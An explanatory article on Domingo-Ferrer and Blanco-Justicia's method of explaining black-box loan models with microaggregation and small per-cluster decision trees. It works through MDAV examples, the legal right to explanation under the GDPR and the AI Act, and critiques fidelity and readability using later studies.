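# Explaining black-box models with small decision trees: the work of Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Alberto Blanco-Justicia

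## Why the authors say automated decisions must be explained

Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Alberto Blanco-Justicia are privacy researchers at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Spain. They study how an organisation can use or publish records about people without exposing anyone in them. Domingo-Ferrer has worked for more than two decades on microaggregation, a technique that groups similar records and releases an average for each group. He, Soria-Comas, Sánchez and other colleagues used it to protect data sets that analysts still need to work with. In 2019 Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia applied microaggregation to the problem of explaining a machine-learning model's decision to the person it affects.

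Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application based on the output of a neural network it trained on old loans. The staff can print out every number inside the network and still be unable to tell her why she was rejected. The network is a black-box model, which means a trained model that people cannot follow from input to decision.

A decision tree is much easier to follow. It decides by a sequence of yes/no tests on attributes, the recorded facts about a case. For example, a tree might first test whether the woman earns more than €2,500 a month. If she does, she gets the loan. If she doesn't, the tree tests whether she owes less than €3,000, and she gets the loan only if she does. Each test or end point is a node, so this tree has five. The bank may well prefer to keep its network, because the network gets more cases right, and train a tree to explain the network's decisions. A simpler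 model used to explain a black-box model's decisions is called a surrogate model. A tree that covers every possible applicant gives a global explanation, and one that covers only applicants similar to this woman gives a local one.

The bank can judge its tree by two scores, accuracy and fidelity. Suppose it tests the tree and the network on 1,000 old loans that it kept out of the training. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the true label, here whether the borrower repaid. The network gets 940 right, so its accuracy is 94%. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate, here the tree, gives the same decision as the black-box model, here the network. If they agree on 900 loans, fidelity is 90%. The two scores constrain each other because, with only two possible decisions, the tree is wrong only when it repeats one of the network's 60 mistakes or disagrees with the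 network when the network is right. The tree therefore makes at most 160 mistakes, and its accuracy is at least 84%. Fidelity matters more to the woman at the bank because she wants to know what the network did, including its mistakes.

### The moral case

Machine-learning models already help to grant credit, set insurance premiums and make diagnoses, while public administrations around the world are adopting transparency measures. In *Machine Learning Explainability Through Comprehensible Decision Trees*, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2019) worry that if both trends continue and nobody explains the automated decisions, formally transparent democracies could end up working as "computerized totalitarian societies".

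That is a very strong phrase, and the 2019 paper has only two sentences on the idea behind it. A reader can fill in some of the argument. A city may publish its budget, contracts and council minutes, but a resident whom a model has denied housing benefit can't rebut the reason if nobody gives it to her. If most of the decisions that shape her life are like that, the published records do her little good. It is less clear that this amounts to totalitarianism. A resident who can appeal an opaque decision to a human official with the power to overturn it is far better off than one who can't, and the authors do not discuss appeals. Their claim is easier to defend if it is about the power to contest decisions.

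In the journal version, *Machine learning explainability via microaggregation and shallow decision trees* (2020), Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues keep the political warning, now against an "algorithm-based authoritarian society", and say that explanations also build trust in AI. They add a more practical reason, which is that engineers want to know whether a model has picked up the relevant features. A network can score well on old loans by relying on applicants' postcodes, and its engineers cannot detect this from the score alone.

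Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia argue that explanations should be automatic because there are too many decisions for people to explain. A human auditor might produce a compelling account of one decision, such as a bank's refusal of an applicant, but no one can assume that an auditor will be free for all of them. Small sets of rules, small trees and linear models with few attributes need no auditor because people can read them directly. Deep learning has made the problem worse, since it is much easier to program and train a neural network than to understand why it gives a certain output. The argument from scale has a drawback that the authors don't mention. If no person has time to write the explanations, probably no person has time to check them either, and a faulty one goes straight to the applicant.

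### What can go wrong when the bank hands over a surrogate

The 2019 paper describes three risks of releasing a surrogate model. First, it may expose trade secrets, because training data often hold years of a company's experience, including its failures, and a very detailed surrogate can reveal that experience to competitors. Second, it can reveal more about the black-box model than the owner wants, after the owner has spent time and computing power building it. Third, it may leak personal information about the people whose records were used in training, which would put the owner in conflict with privacy law.

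A model may also be too large to understand. The authors show this with a toy data set that fits on one page as a scatter plot. Each record has two numeric attributes and belongs to one of two classes. The decision tree they trained on it has 303 nodes, made up of 151 tests and 152 end points. Nobody would want to read a tree that size, even though decision trees are considered readable and this problem is far simpler than assessing a loan application.

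All three risks are reasons to release less detail. But a small tree that must cover every applicant will usually have lower fidelity, meaning it matches the network less well. Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia therefore replace the single tree with several small ones. They use microaggregation to sort the training records into groups of similar people and train a tree on each group, so that each tree covers a narrower range of people.

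### Does the law require explanations?

Both papers also cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to the 2019 paper, Article 22 gives citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions that affect them.

Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by statute and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. According to *Consumers’ right to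 explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, people had "widely debated" whether and where the GDPR contains such a right. So in 2019 the authors presented the right as settled when lawyers were still debating it.

Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia turned out to be right that the law gives people a right to an explanation, but wrong about which article provides it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment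 the operator had relied on.

The judges found the right in Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. They reasoned that Article 15 must give "a genuine right to an explanation" because Article 22 lets people contest the decision, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. This argument is close to the sounder reading of the authors' political worry.

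The Court also said that a company cannot meet its duty to explain by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible, and that the complexity of the system is no excuse. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A 303-node tree would surely fail this standard, but a five-node tree suits it well because the applicant can trace her path to the refusal and see which test, answered differently, leads to a loan. Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia had a related reason to like such explanations. They cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found from social science research that people mostly want to know why they got this decision and not another one.

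The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", but a surrogate tree is a separate model that the bank did not use to assess the applicant. If the bank relies on the tree to tell her that another €400 a month would have got her the loan, and the network would have refused her anyway, the bank has misinformed her. The judgment does not deal with surrogates. To comply with it, a bank that relied on one would presumably have to show that the surrogate matches the network in cases like hers.

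Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. Two of the authors' three risks therefore remain legitimate legal concerns, but a company can't refuse to explain a decision merely by citing them. This is a decent argument for their project, which tries to build explanations that a company can release without a dispute over trade secrets.

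The EU has since added a second right in its 2024 AI Act. Under *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, points out that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the refused loan would qualify. The article covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include those of a loan officer who follows the model's advice. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and BEUC concludes that it does not apply whenever the GDPR explanation is available.

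Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation signed that July, did not change that date but postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For credit scoring and the other uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before then mostly stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86's right to an explanation will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027, and for some years people are likely to rely mainly on the GDPR.

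### An objection: explanations without ethical value

A legal right to explanations does not mean that the explanations help people. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2025) argues that post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces for a black-box model's decisions, have no ethical value.

Robbins divides decisions by whether anyone can check them. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy. The biopsy gives doctor and patient all the control they need, and an account of the edge patterns that the model picked up adds nothing of ethical importance. Loans and job applications are different because no test shows that the model chose correctly. In those cases, he says, people need to judge the considerations behind the decision, and a post-hoc explanation can't be trusted to report them. He compares it to a translation from a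 language that no one can read. An explanation might reveal that a loan model relied on race, but the model probably never received race as an input. It may have found a stand-in for race in some combination of features that no human would recognise, and the explanation will miss it. He advises avoiding black-box models altogether where people need to understand a decision.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to the authors' trees. Robbins is criticizing LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each input contributed to a decision, for putting one opaque process on top of another. But anyone can read a small decision tree from top to bottom. The bank can also measure how often the tree and the network agree, while Robbins's reader has no such check on the unknown language. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because two models can reach the same decisions for different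 reasons. If income and postcode are correlated in the bank's data, a tree that tests income may nearly always agree with a network that relies on postcode. The applicant would then get a clear but false idea of why the bank refused her.

The authors' engineering reason is a better reply to Robbins. He grants that explanations can work as a "hypothesis generator", since an unexpected feature in a model that detects skin cancer may be worth investigating even if the explanation describes the model imperfectly. He doesn't extend this to hiring, where he thinks a committee has no reason to accept a criterion just because an algorithm points to it. But an engineer uses the explanation to look for faults, not to decide whom to hire or lend to. If a tree splits on postcode, the engineer can take real applications, change only the postcode, and see whether the network's decisions change. That test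 runs on the black-box model itself, so it doesn't matter much whether the tree describes the model perfectly. If the test reveals discrimination and the bank fixes the model, the explanation has done some ethical good. In later work along these lines, *Explaining misclassification and attacks in deep learning via random forests*, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer use collections of small trees to work out which features contribute to a black-box model's wrong decisions, including when the model has been attacked.

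This reply covers only the faults that a tree happens to reveal, and Robbins's unrecognisable stand-ins for race may never appear in one. It also helps the engineer more than the woman who wanted the loan, who can't run the test herself because she has the tree but not the network. The bank can run it for her by changing her income or debts in the input and reporting the network's output. That would come closer to what the Court of Justice suggested than the tree alone.

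## How the small trees are built and given to the people affected

Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer chose microaggregation to group the training records because it sets a minimum size for every group. Many other clustering methods could leave an unusual applicant in a group of her own, and the bank would then disclose her finances by releasing that group's average.

### Microaggregation and k-anonymity

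Deleting names does not make a data set anonymous. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra (2005), in *Ordinal, Continuous and Heterogeneous k-Anonymity Through Microaggregation*, point out that a job and a town can together identify someone, because everyone knows who the doctor in a small village is. A quasi-identifier is a combination of attributes, like this one, that an outsider can match against other information. Almost any attribute could be part of one, so the bank would have to delete nearly all of the attributes to remove every quasi-identifier.

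k-anonymity is a standard for how well people blend in. A data set meets it if every combination of quasi-identifier values in the data appears in at least k records. If k is 3, someone who looks up the village doctor finds at least three records that fit and can't tell which is hers.

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney, who introduced the standard in 1998, met it by making values less precise and deleting any that still stood out. For instance, an income of 34 might become "30 to 40". Domingo-Ferrer and Torra objected that this turns a number into a label. An analyst can no longer tell whether the incomes in that range were mostly near the bottom or the top.

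Microaggregation keeps numerical data numerical. The data owner groups the records into clusters of at least k and replaces each record with its cluster's centroid, which is the average record. If the clustering uses all the quasi-identifiers at once, each record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k − 1 others, so the data set is k-anonymous.

### How MDAV forms the clusters

A good clustering puts records close to their centroid. The usual score is the sum of squared distances from each record to the centroid of its cluster, and lower is better. With a single attribute, a computer can find the best clustering quickly. With several attributes the problem is NP-hard, as *Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (2015) notes, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large data set. The 2019 paper therefore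 uses a shortcut called MDAV (maximum distance to average vector), which works from the edges of the data inwards:

1. Compute the average of all the records that are not yet in a cluster.
2. Find the record farthest from that average, and then the record farthest from that one.
3. Put each of these two extreme records in a cluster with its k − 1 nearest neighbours.
4. Repeat while at least 3k records remain.
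5. If between 2k and 3k − 1 records remain, form one more cluster around the record farthest from their average and put the rest in a final cluster. If fewer than 2k remain, they all go into the final cluster.

Suppose the bank has nine old applications and records only yearly income, in thousands of euros: 10, 12, 14, 30, 34, 38, 60, 66 and 75. Loan officers refused the first four applicants and approved the other five. The true label is the officer's decision, not whether the borrower repaid. The bank sets k to 3.

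The average income is about 37.7, and the record farthest from it is 75. The record farthest from 75 is 10. MDAV groups 75 with 66 and 60, and 10 with 12 and 14. The remaining records, 30, 34 and 38, form the last cluster. The centroids are 12, 34 and 67, and the sum of squared distances is 154.

These clusters look natural because k happened to match the size of the groups in the data. MDAV puts exactly k records in every cluster except the last, whether or not the data fall into groups of that size. If the bank sets k to 2, MDAV produces {10, 12}, {66, 75}, {38, 60} and {14, 30, 34}. The applicant on 38 is now grouped with the one on 60 instead of the one on 34, and the sum rises to 508.5. The three earlier clusters would still be allowed, since each has more than two records, but MDAV can't produce them when k is 2.

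Something similar happens with real data. In *Blocking Methods for Microdata Protection*, Domingo-Ferrer (2008) ran MDAV on a standard test set of 4,096 records with 11 attributes. With k at 5, the sum was 750. It fell to 713 when he divided the data into blocks of at most 100 records and ran MDAV within each block, even though blocks limit which records can be grouped together. With k at 3, the blocks made the result much worse, raising the sum from 217 to 457. He had introduced the blocks for speed. The time microaggregation takes grows with the square of the number of records, so twice as many loans take four times as long.

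### One tree per cluster

In Algorithm 1 of the 2019 paper, the owner of the data and the black-box model groups the training records into clusters, computes the centroid of each cluster, and trains one decision tree on the records in each cluster. The owner does this before anyone asks for an explanation.

In the example, the tree for {30, 34, 38} needs one test. The officers refused the applicant on 30 and accepted the other two, so the tree splits at 32, halfway between 30 and 34. The officers refused everyone in {10, 12, 14} and accepted everyone in {60, 66, 75}, so each of those trees is a single end point, with no tests, that gives everyone in its group the same decision.

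Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer train each tree on a subset of the network's own training data, using the true labels rather than the network's decisions. They report that some trees have no tests and attribute this to clusters whose records all have the same class in the data.

Training the tree on true labels is the weakest part of the method, because the tree then describes the data rather than the model. The split at 32 comes from loan officers' decisions on applicants at 30 and 34, so it would be at 32 no matter what the network does with an applicant at 33.

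Other researchers build local explanations from the model's own behaviour. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines the task as learning a readable model that mimics the black-box model near the case in question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Process Mining* (2020) is closer to Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia's design because it also trains one decision tree per cluster, but its trees learn to reproduce the scores that a deep-learning model gives to the cases in each cluster.

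Training the trees on the true labels has some merit. If the network is accurate, a tree that learns these labels will usually match the network's decisions too. The exceptions are the network's mistakes, which are the decisions an applicant has most reason to contest.

The owner has full access to the network, so it could easily run the training records through it and use the network's decisions as labels. This might not change the tree much, though, because networks often reproduce the labels of the records they learned from. If this network refuses the applicant with an income of 30 and accepts the one with 34, the tree still splits at 32. The bank would do better to run new cases through the network, including invented applicants with incomes of 31, 32 and 33. The process-mining paper partly does this by using validation data, which the developers kept apart from the training records.

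*Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) set out to compare rules learned from the original data with rules learned from a black-box model's decisions, to see whether the second kind is needed. According to the paper, no earlier research was known on whether a black-box model and its rule-based surrogate reach the same decisions on the same basis.

### Which tree the applicant gets

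The 2019 paper gives two procedures for handing out the trees. In Protocol 1, the applicant submits her data and gets back the network's decision, the centroid closest to her data, and the tree for that centroid's cluster.

Choosing and building this tree does not involve the network. If the bank replaced the network with a different model trained on the same records, the applicant would get the same tree even if the decision changed. The tree may therefore contradict the decision it is supposed to explain.

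Protocol 2 deals with contradictions between the tree and the network. The authors call it guided provision because the network's decision guides the search for a tree. The bank runs the applicant's data through the trees in order, starting with the one whose centroid is nearest to her. It gives her the first tree that agrees with the network, along with that tree's centroid. If none of the N nearest trees agrees, she gets the nearest one anyway. The authors limit the search to N trees because a tree for people very unlike her would explain little.

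Now suppose someone with an income of 33 applies to the bank and the network refuses her.

| Incomes in cluster | Centroid | Distance from 33 | Tree | Result for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 34, 38 | 34 | 1 | Grant above 32, otherwise refuse | Grant |
| 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 21 | Refuse everyone | Refuse |
| 60, 66, 75 | 67 | 34 | Grant everyone | Grant |

Under Protocol 1, a loan applicant can receive a refusal along with a decision tree under which she would get the loan. She would be right to complain, though she can at least see from the mismatch that something is odd about her case.

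Under Protocol 2 with N = 3, the bank skips the nearest tree because it disagrees with the network, and gives her the next one, for the cluster around 12, which agrees. But that tree is just the word "refuse", which taken literally means that the bank never lends to anyone. It includes no test that she failed and no income that would have been enough, and it comes from people who earn less than half what she does.

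This counts as a success for fidelity because the tree and the network agree. But with only two possible decisions, a bank that can try several trees will easily find one that agrees. Even if three trees decided by coin toss, there would be a seven in eight chance that at least one agreed with the network. Guided provision has some value because the applicant rarely sees a contradiction, but it only changes which tree she sees and reveals nothing more about the network. A bank that uses it should at least tell her when her nearest tree disagreed with the network.

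The authors also expect their explanations to be stable, meaning that similar people get similar ones, because everyone near the same centroid gets the same tree. But similar people on opposite sides of a boundary between clusters can get different trees. The midpoint between the centroids 12 and 34 is 23, so under Protocol 1 an applicant with an income of 22 gets the tree that refuses everyone, while an applicant with an income of 24 gets the tree that grants loans above 32. Both are refused, but only the second can see from her tree what income she needs.

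### What changes when the bank raises k

The bank's choice of k affects privacy, representativeness and comprehensibility. Raising k improves privacy because each centroid stands for more people. This protection applies to the centroid, since the trees are trained on the original records, not on averages.

Representativeness, the number of cases that one explanation covers, also rises with k. In the experiment with 20,000 training records, k = 20 produces about 1,000 trees, while k = 10,000 produces two.

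The trees become harder to understand as k grows, because a larger cluster covers more varied people and its tree needs more tests to separate them. Even with nine applicants, the average tree size increases. With k at 3, the trees have 1, 3 and 1 nodes, an average of about 1.7. With k at 4, MDAV makes the clusters {38, 60, 66, 75} and {10, 12, 14, 30, 34}, and the average is 2. With k at 9, there is a single tree with 3 nodes. Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia therefore advise using the smallest k that gives enough privacy.

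A very small tree isn't always a better explanation, however. With k at 4, the woman with an income of 33 is closest to the cluster of five, whose tree again splits at 32 and would grant her the loan. The other tree grants everyone a loan. Neither tree matches the network's refusal, so Protocol 2 gives her the nearest one, even though its answer is wrong. She still learns more from it than from the one-word tree she got when k was 3. She can see that the officers' decisions changed at about her income, and she has good grounds to ask why the network's decision differs from theirs.

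### Shallow trees and distances between categories

In the 2019 version, the bank can keep the trees small only by keeping the clusters small. In the 2020 journal version, Sánchez and colleagues limit the depth of each tree directly. Depth is the largest number of tests an applicant can face before a decision. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d end points and 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes in total, so a tree of depth 3 has at most 15 nodes, however many records it learns from.

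This lets a bank raise k for privacy without giving applicants a huge tree, but it makes the tree less accurate. If no tests are left and an end point still contains both refused and accepted applicants, the tree assigns them all the majority's decision, which is wrong for those in the minority.

The 2020 paper also improves the treatment of categories. MDAV and both protocols depend on distances, which are easy to measure between two incomes but not between two occupations. Domingo-Ferrer and Torra note that when categories have no natural order, two values can only be compared for equality. By that standard, a nurse is as different from a doctor as from a welder, so the clusters will mix people who have little in common.

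Sánchez and colleagues use ontologies, which are structured maps of how concepts relate. An ontology might place nurses and doctors under health workers, welders under tradespeople, and both groups under workers. One simple measure of distance is the number of links between two entries, so a nurse is two links from a doctor (up to health workers and down again) and four from a welder. A cluster's "average" occupation can then be the one with the smallest total distance to the occupations of everyone in the cluster.

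The distances are only as good as the ontology they are based on. An ontology of occupations groups people by the kind of work they do, but a lender may care more about how steady their pay is. A hospital nurse on a permanent contract and a nurse who works occasional shifts have the same occupation but very different prospects of repaying a loan.

### When the owner restricts access

So far the bank has built the trees itself, with full access to its own network and records. An applicant who distrusts the bank has little reason to trust its trees. The bank may also refuse to open the model to outsiders to protect trade secrets. At the end of their August 2019 paper, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer list explanations by third parties or by the affected people as future work. They suggest having those people cooperate or using smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out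 automatically.

Three months earlier, Domingo-Ferrer, Pérez-Solà and Blanco-Justicia (2019) had proposed a cooperative approach in *Explanation of Deep Models with Limited Interaction for Trade Secret and Privacy Preservation*. People who have received automated decisions each share their own attributes and the decision they got. Together they can work out rules that approximate the model, with only limited access to it or none beyond the decisions they already have. They can also check the rules for signs of discrimination.

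This scheme avoids the problem with true labels, because the only labels the group has are the model's decisions. Suppose the refused woman on 33 finds two other applicants, one on 31 whom the network refused and one on 35 whom it accepted. A tree trained on these three cases splits at 34. It matches the network's decision in her case and gives her a relevant reason, which neither protocol did with the bank's nine records.

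This cooperation is harder to organise, though. Refused applicants have more reason to join than accepted ones, and a group made up only of refused applicants learns nothing about what would have got them a loan. Members also have to reveal something about their finances, so the risk to privacy shifts from the people in the training data to the people who want explanations. That is why the cooperation was designed to preserve privacy.

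In *Generating Deep Learning Model-Specific Explanations at the End User's Side*, Haffar, Jebreel and colleagues (2022) consider a different outsider, a customer who pays for access to a provider's model and wants to check it independently. The customer might be a small lender that can't afford to collect the data for its own network. It can send cases to the model and get predictions back, but it can't look inside the model.

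In their method, the customer trains a local surrogate model to approximate the provider's. This requires unlabelled data similar to the provider's training data but only 0.5% as large, or 100 records for a model trained on 20,000. The surrogate's gradients measure how its output responds to a small change in each input. The customer uses them to find a slightly altered case that gets a different decision, such as a refused applicant's application with a somewhat higher income. Haffar and colleagues tested the method on images and tabular data, and found the explanations consistent with those they could get from inside the provider's model.

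Their surrogate is another deep-learning model rather than a small tree that anyone can read, so the altered case is the entire explanation. It shows what would have changed the decision, which the Court of Justice considered important for credit profiles, but it gives the applicant no rule to apply to herself. She also can't produce the explanation alone, because she is unlikely to have 100 other people's applications.

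Haffar and colleagues suggest that the provider could supply the data, to build trust in its model. The check would then be less independent, because the provider could choose data on which the model behaves well. Providers may also be reluctant to help, because the method gives customers an approximate copy of a model they pay to use.

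## How closely the trees match the black box and how readable they are

Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer tested their method on artificial data. For the 2019 paper, they generated 30,000 records, each with ten numeric attributes and one of two classes, and kept 10,000 for testing. The software function they used spreads each class across clumps, which probably suits a method that begins by clustering.

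Their black-box model, a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, had an accuracy of 94.22%. For comparison, they trained a single global tree on all 20,000 training records. It had an accuracy of 88.37% and, with 2,935 nodes, was far too big to read. They then built the clustered trees, with k ranging from 20 to 10,000.

### How often the trees and the network agree

Under Protocol 1, which gives each person the tree of the nearest cluster, the tree and the network agreed on about 90% of the test records. Guided provision with N = 3 raised this to as much as 97%.

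The rise from 90% to 97% doesn't show that the more distant trees describe the network, because guided provision picks a tree that agrees with it. The nearest tree disagreed with the network in about 1,000 of the 10,000 test cases, and at least one of two more distant trees agreed with it in about 700 of those. If those two trees had decided by coin toss, at least one would have agreed in three-quarters of the cases, or about 750.

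The accuracy figures suggest that the trees contradicted the network more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Under Protocol 1 the trees were about five points less accurate than the network, so they made roughly 1,080 mistakes on the test records while the network made 578. If the two disagreed on 1,000 records, the network must have been right on about 750 of them and the trees on about 250. By these estimates, which rely on rounded published figures, the trees contradicted about 8% of the network's correct decisions and about 40% of its wrong ones. This is expected of trees trained on the true labels.

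Guided provision removes most of these contradictions. The trees' accuracy is then about two points below the network's. By the same arithmetic, they contradict only about 50 of the network's 578 mistakes, so few of the people the network wrongly refused would see a mismatch.

The authors give inconsistent accuracy figures for Protocol 1 with small clusters. They say it was about five points less accurate than the network for every k, and basically as accurate as the global tree. But they also say it beat the global tree by around 5% when k was between 20 and 200, which would put it at about 93.4%, less than one point below the network. The 5% advantage is probably the mistake, since they add that k has little effect on accuracy.

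### Same decisions, different reasons

Even a tree that matched the network perfectly might base its decisions on different features, as with income and postcode. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) unintentionally provide a good example from real data in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. They used two versions of an algorithm called Trepan to extract trees from a neural network that assessed loan applications. Trepan trains a tree on the network's decisions, including those on new cases that the algorithm generates.

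Standard Trepan could test any attribute. The new version, Trepan Reloaded, prefers attributes that an ontology classes as general concepts and ignores any that are missing from it. The ontology used here did not include credit history or education, and one of the resulting trees tested the applicant's gender first. The two versions matched the network almost equally often, in 92.75% and 92.64% of cases on average. A woman whose application was refused might conclude from one tree that her credit history was the problem and from the other that her gender was, and she could not use the fidelity scores to decide which to believe.

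The 2019 paper doesn't test how often the network would change its decision if people made the changes that their trees suggest.

### A test on real data

Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, ran an independent comparison on 20 real data sets, including credit approvals, heart disease and spam. Their black-box models were built with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They compared the 2020 method of Sánchez and colleagues with a method that condenses all of XGBoost's trees into one, and with a new method of their own. Averaging their results over the 20 data sets gives these figures:

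| Method | Fidelity | Tests per decision | Highest fidelity (ties included) | Lowest fidelity (outright) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez and colleagues | 88% | 2.7 | 5 data sets | 11 data sets |
| Single condensed tree | 90% | 7.1 | 8 data sets | 6 data sets |
| Pensa and colleagues | 91% | 2.5 | 11 data sets | 1 data set |

The 88% is close to the 90% that Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer got on artificial data. The two figures are comparable because Pensa and colleagues appear to have used the nearest cluster's tree every time, without guided provision. Fidelity ranged from 100% on voting records to 60% on heart disease, where the model had to choose among five classes. On credit approvals it was 92%, with fewer than three tests per decision.

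The small trees came last in fidelity more often than not, but usually by a small margin. The single condensed tree's advantage in fidelity over them was not statistically significant, and it needed more than twice as many tests to reach a decision. For short decision paths, the small trees had an average rank of 1.65 out of 3, against 3.00 for the condensed tree, which came last every time. On the largest data set, the small trees took between two seconds and three minutes to build, while the condensed tree took more than 53 hours.

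Pensa and colleagues chose the cluster size that gave the highest fidelity, rather than choosing it for privacy. On eight of the data sets, this size produced only three trees. For the largest, a census data set, that means about 11,000 people per cluster. This is encouraging because it suggests that a bank with many records can set k very high for privacy without losing fidelity.

Pensa's own method addresses weaknesses in the original with two changes. It groups people by their SHAP scores, so a cluster contains people for whom similar attributes mattered to the model, and it trains each tree on the model's decisions instead of the true labels. The comparison doesn't show which change helped more. But the method sets no minimum cluster size, so it loses the k-anonymity that microaggregation was meant to provide. When a person's tree disagrees with the model, she gets her SHAP scores, which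 seems more honest than giving her a tree from another cluster, as guided provision does. *Explaining Random Forest and XGBoost with Shallow Decision Trees* (Pensa, 2025) extends the approach to a second kind of black-box model and again finds competitive fidelity with simpler explanations.

### Can people read the trees?

In the 2019 experiment, the trees stayed well below 100 nodes for k up to 200 (k = 200 divides the training data into about 100 clusters). Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer think that a tree with 100 or more nodes is not much use as an explanation, and that people understand trees best when they have no more than 10 or 20 nodes. They didn't check these limits with people. Their measure gives the best possible score to a tree with no tests, and they leave open whether such a tree is useful as an explanation.

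In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The trees had between 4 and 20 nodes. Across 11 trees, the difficulty ratings correlated at 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.97 with the number of end points, where 1 would be a perfect match. The number of nodes is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty in the size range that Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer recommend. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to much larger trees.

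The tree's size mattered less than how far down people had to read to answer the question. This supports the depth limit in the 2020 paper.

The respondents got 97.6% of the questions right when asked to follow a tree to its answer. They did worse when asked which attributes would have to change for an animal to end up in a different class. The experts got 96% of these questions right and the students 83%. A refused applicant wants an answer to this second kind of question. Most applicants have never taken a course in data mining, so they would probably do worse than the students.

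Confalonieri and colleagues tested 63 people using trees about loans or heart disease. They showed participants a case, such as a man with three children who was not eligible for a loan, and asked what he could do to change the outcome. With standard Trepan's trees, participants answered correctly 49% of the time and took almost two minutes on average. With Trepan Reloaded's trees, they answered correctly 67% of the time and took about one minute. The participants were not typical bank customers, since 28 had a PhD and 47 already had some familiarity with decision trees.

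The study included trees with up to 30 tests, which is about 60 nodes if each test has two outcomes. On simpler questions, larger trees made people slower and less accurate, as the authors would expect. But Trepan Reloaded's trees were easier to use even after the researchers accounted for size, apparently because their tests used more familiar concepts. A node count doesn't measure familiarity, so a tree about income scores the same as a tree of the same size about an obscure financial ratio.

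A short path can also contain a test that doesn't affect the outcome, a problem that *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) addresses. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant owns her home, and both branches then lead to refusal if her income is below €32,000. A refused homeowner will see home ownership on her path and may think it counted against her.

### The turn to random forests

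By 2022, Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer had written that even trees of limited depth may be too hard to understand when a large model uses many attributes. They turned to random forests, collections of trees that each learn from a random part of the data. This extended Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer's earlier work on why models make mistakes.

The group's forests had 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 5 and an average of 62 nodes each, which is an odd way to make explanations easier to read. A tree of that depth can have at most 63 nodes, so nearly all of them were as big as the limit allowed, and three times the size the 2019 paper recommends. The group suggests showing people one or a few trees that agree with the black-box model, but a matching tree is even easier to find among 1,000 than among three, so the agreement means even less.

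The forest makes more sense as a tool for engineers, who don't have to read it. For each case the black-box model gets wrong, the group's algorithm finds the trees that make the same mistake. It then averages each attribute's importance across those trees.

The group measures an attribute's importance with Gini impurity, a score for how mixed the classes in a set of records are. The impurity is the sum of f(1 − f) over all classes, where f is each class's share of the set. Ten loans with five refusals and five approvals have an impurity of 0.5. Suppose a test on income splits them into one set with four refusals and one approval, and another with one refusal and four approvals. Each set has an impurity of 0.32, so the test reduces impurity by 0.18. An attribute's importance is its share of all such reductions in the tree, with more weight for tests that more records reach.

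The calculation covers the whole tree, not just the path the misclassified case took, so an attribute can get a high score for a mistake even if the case never reached a test on that attribute.

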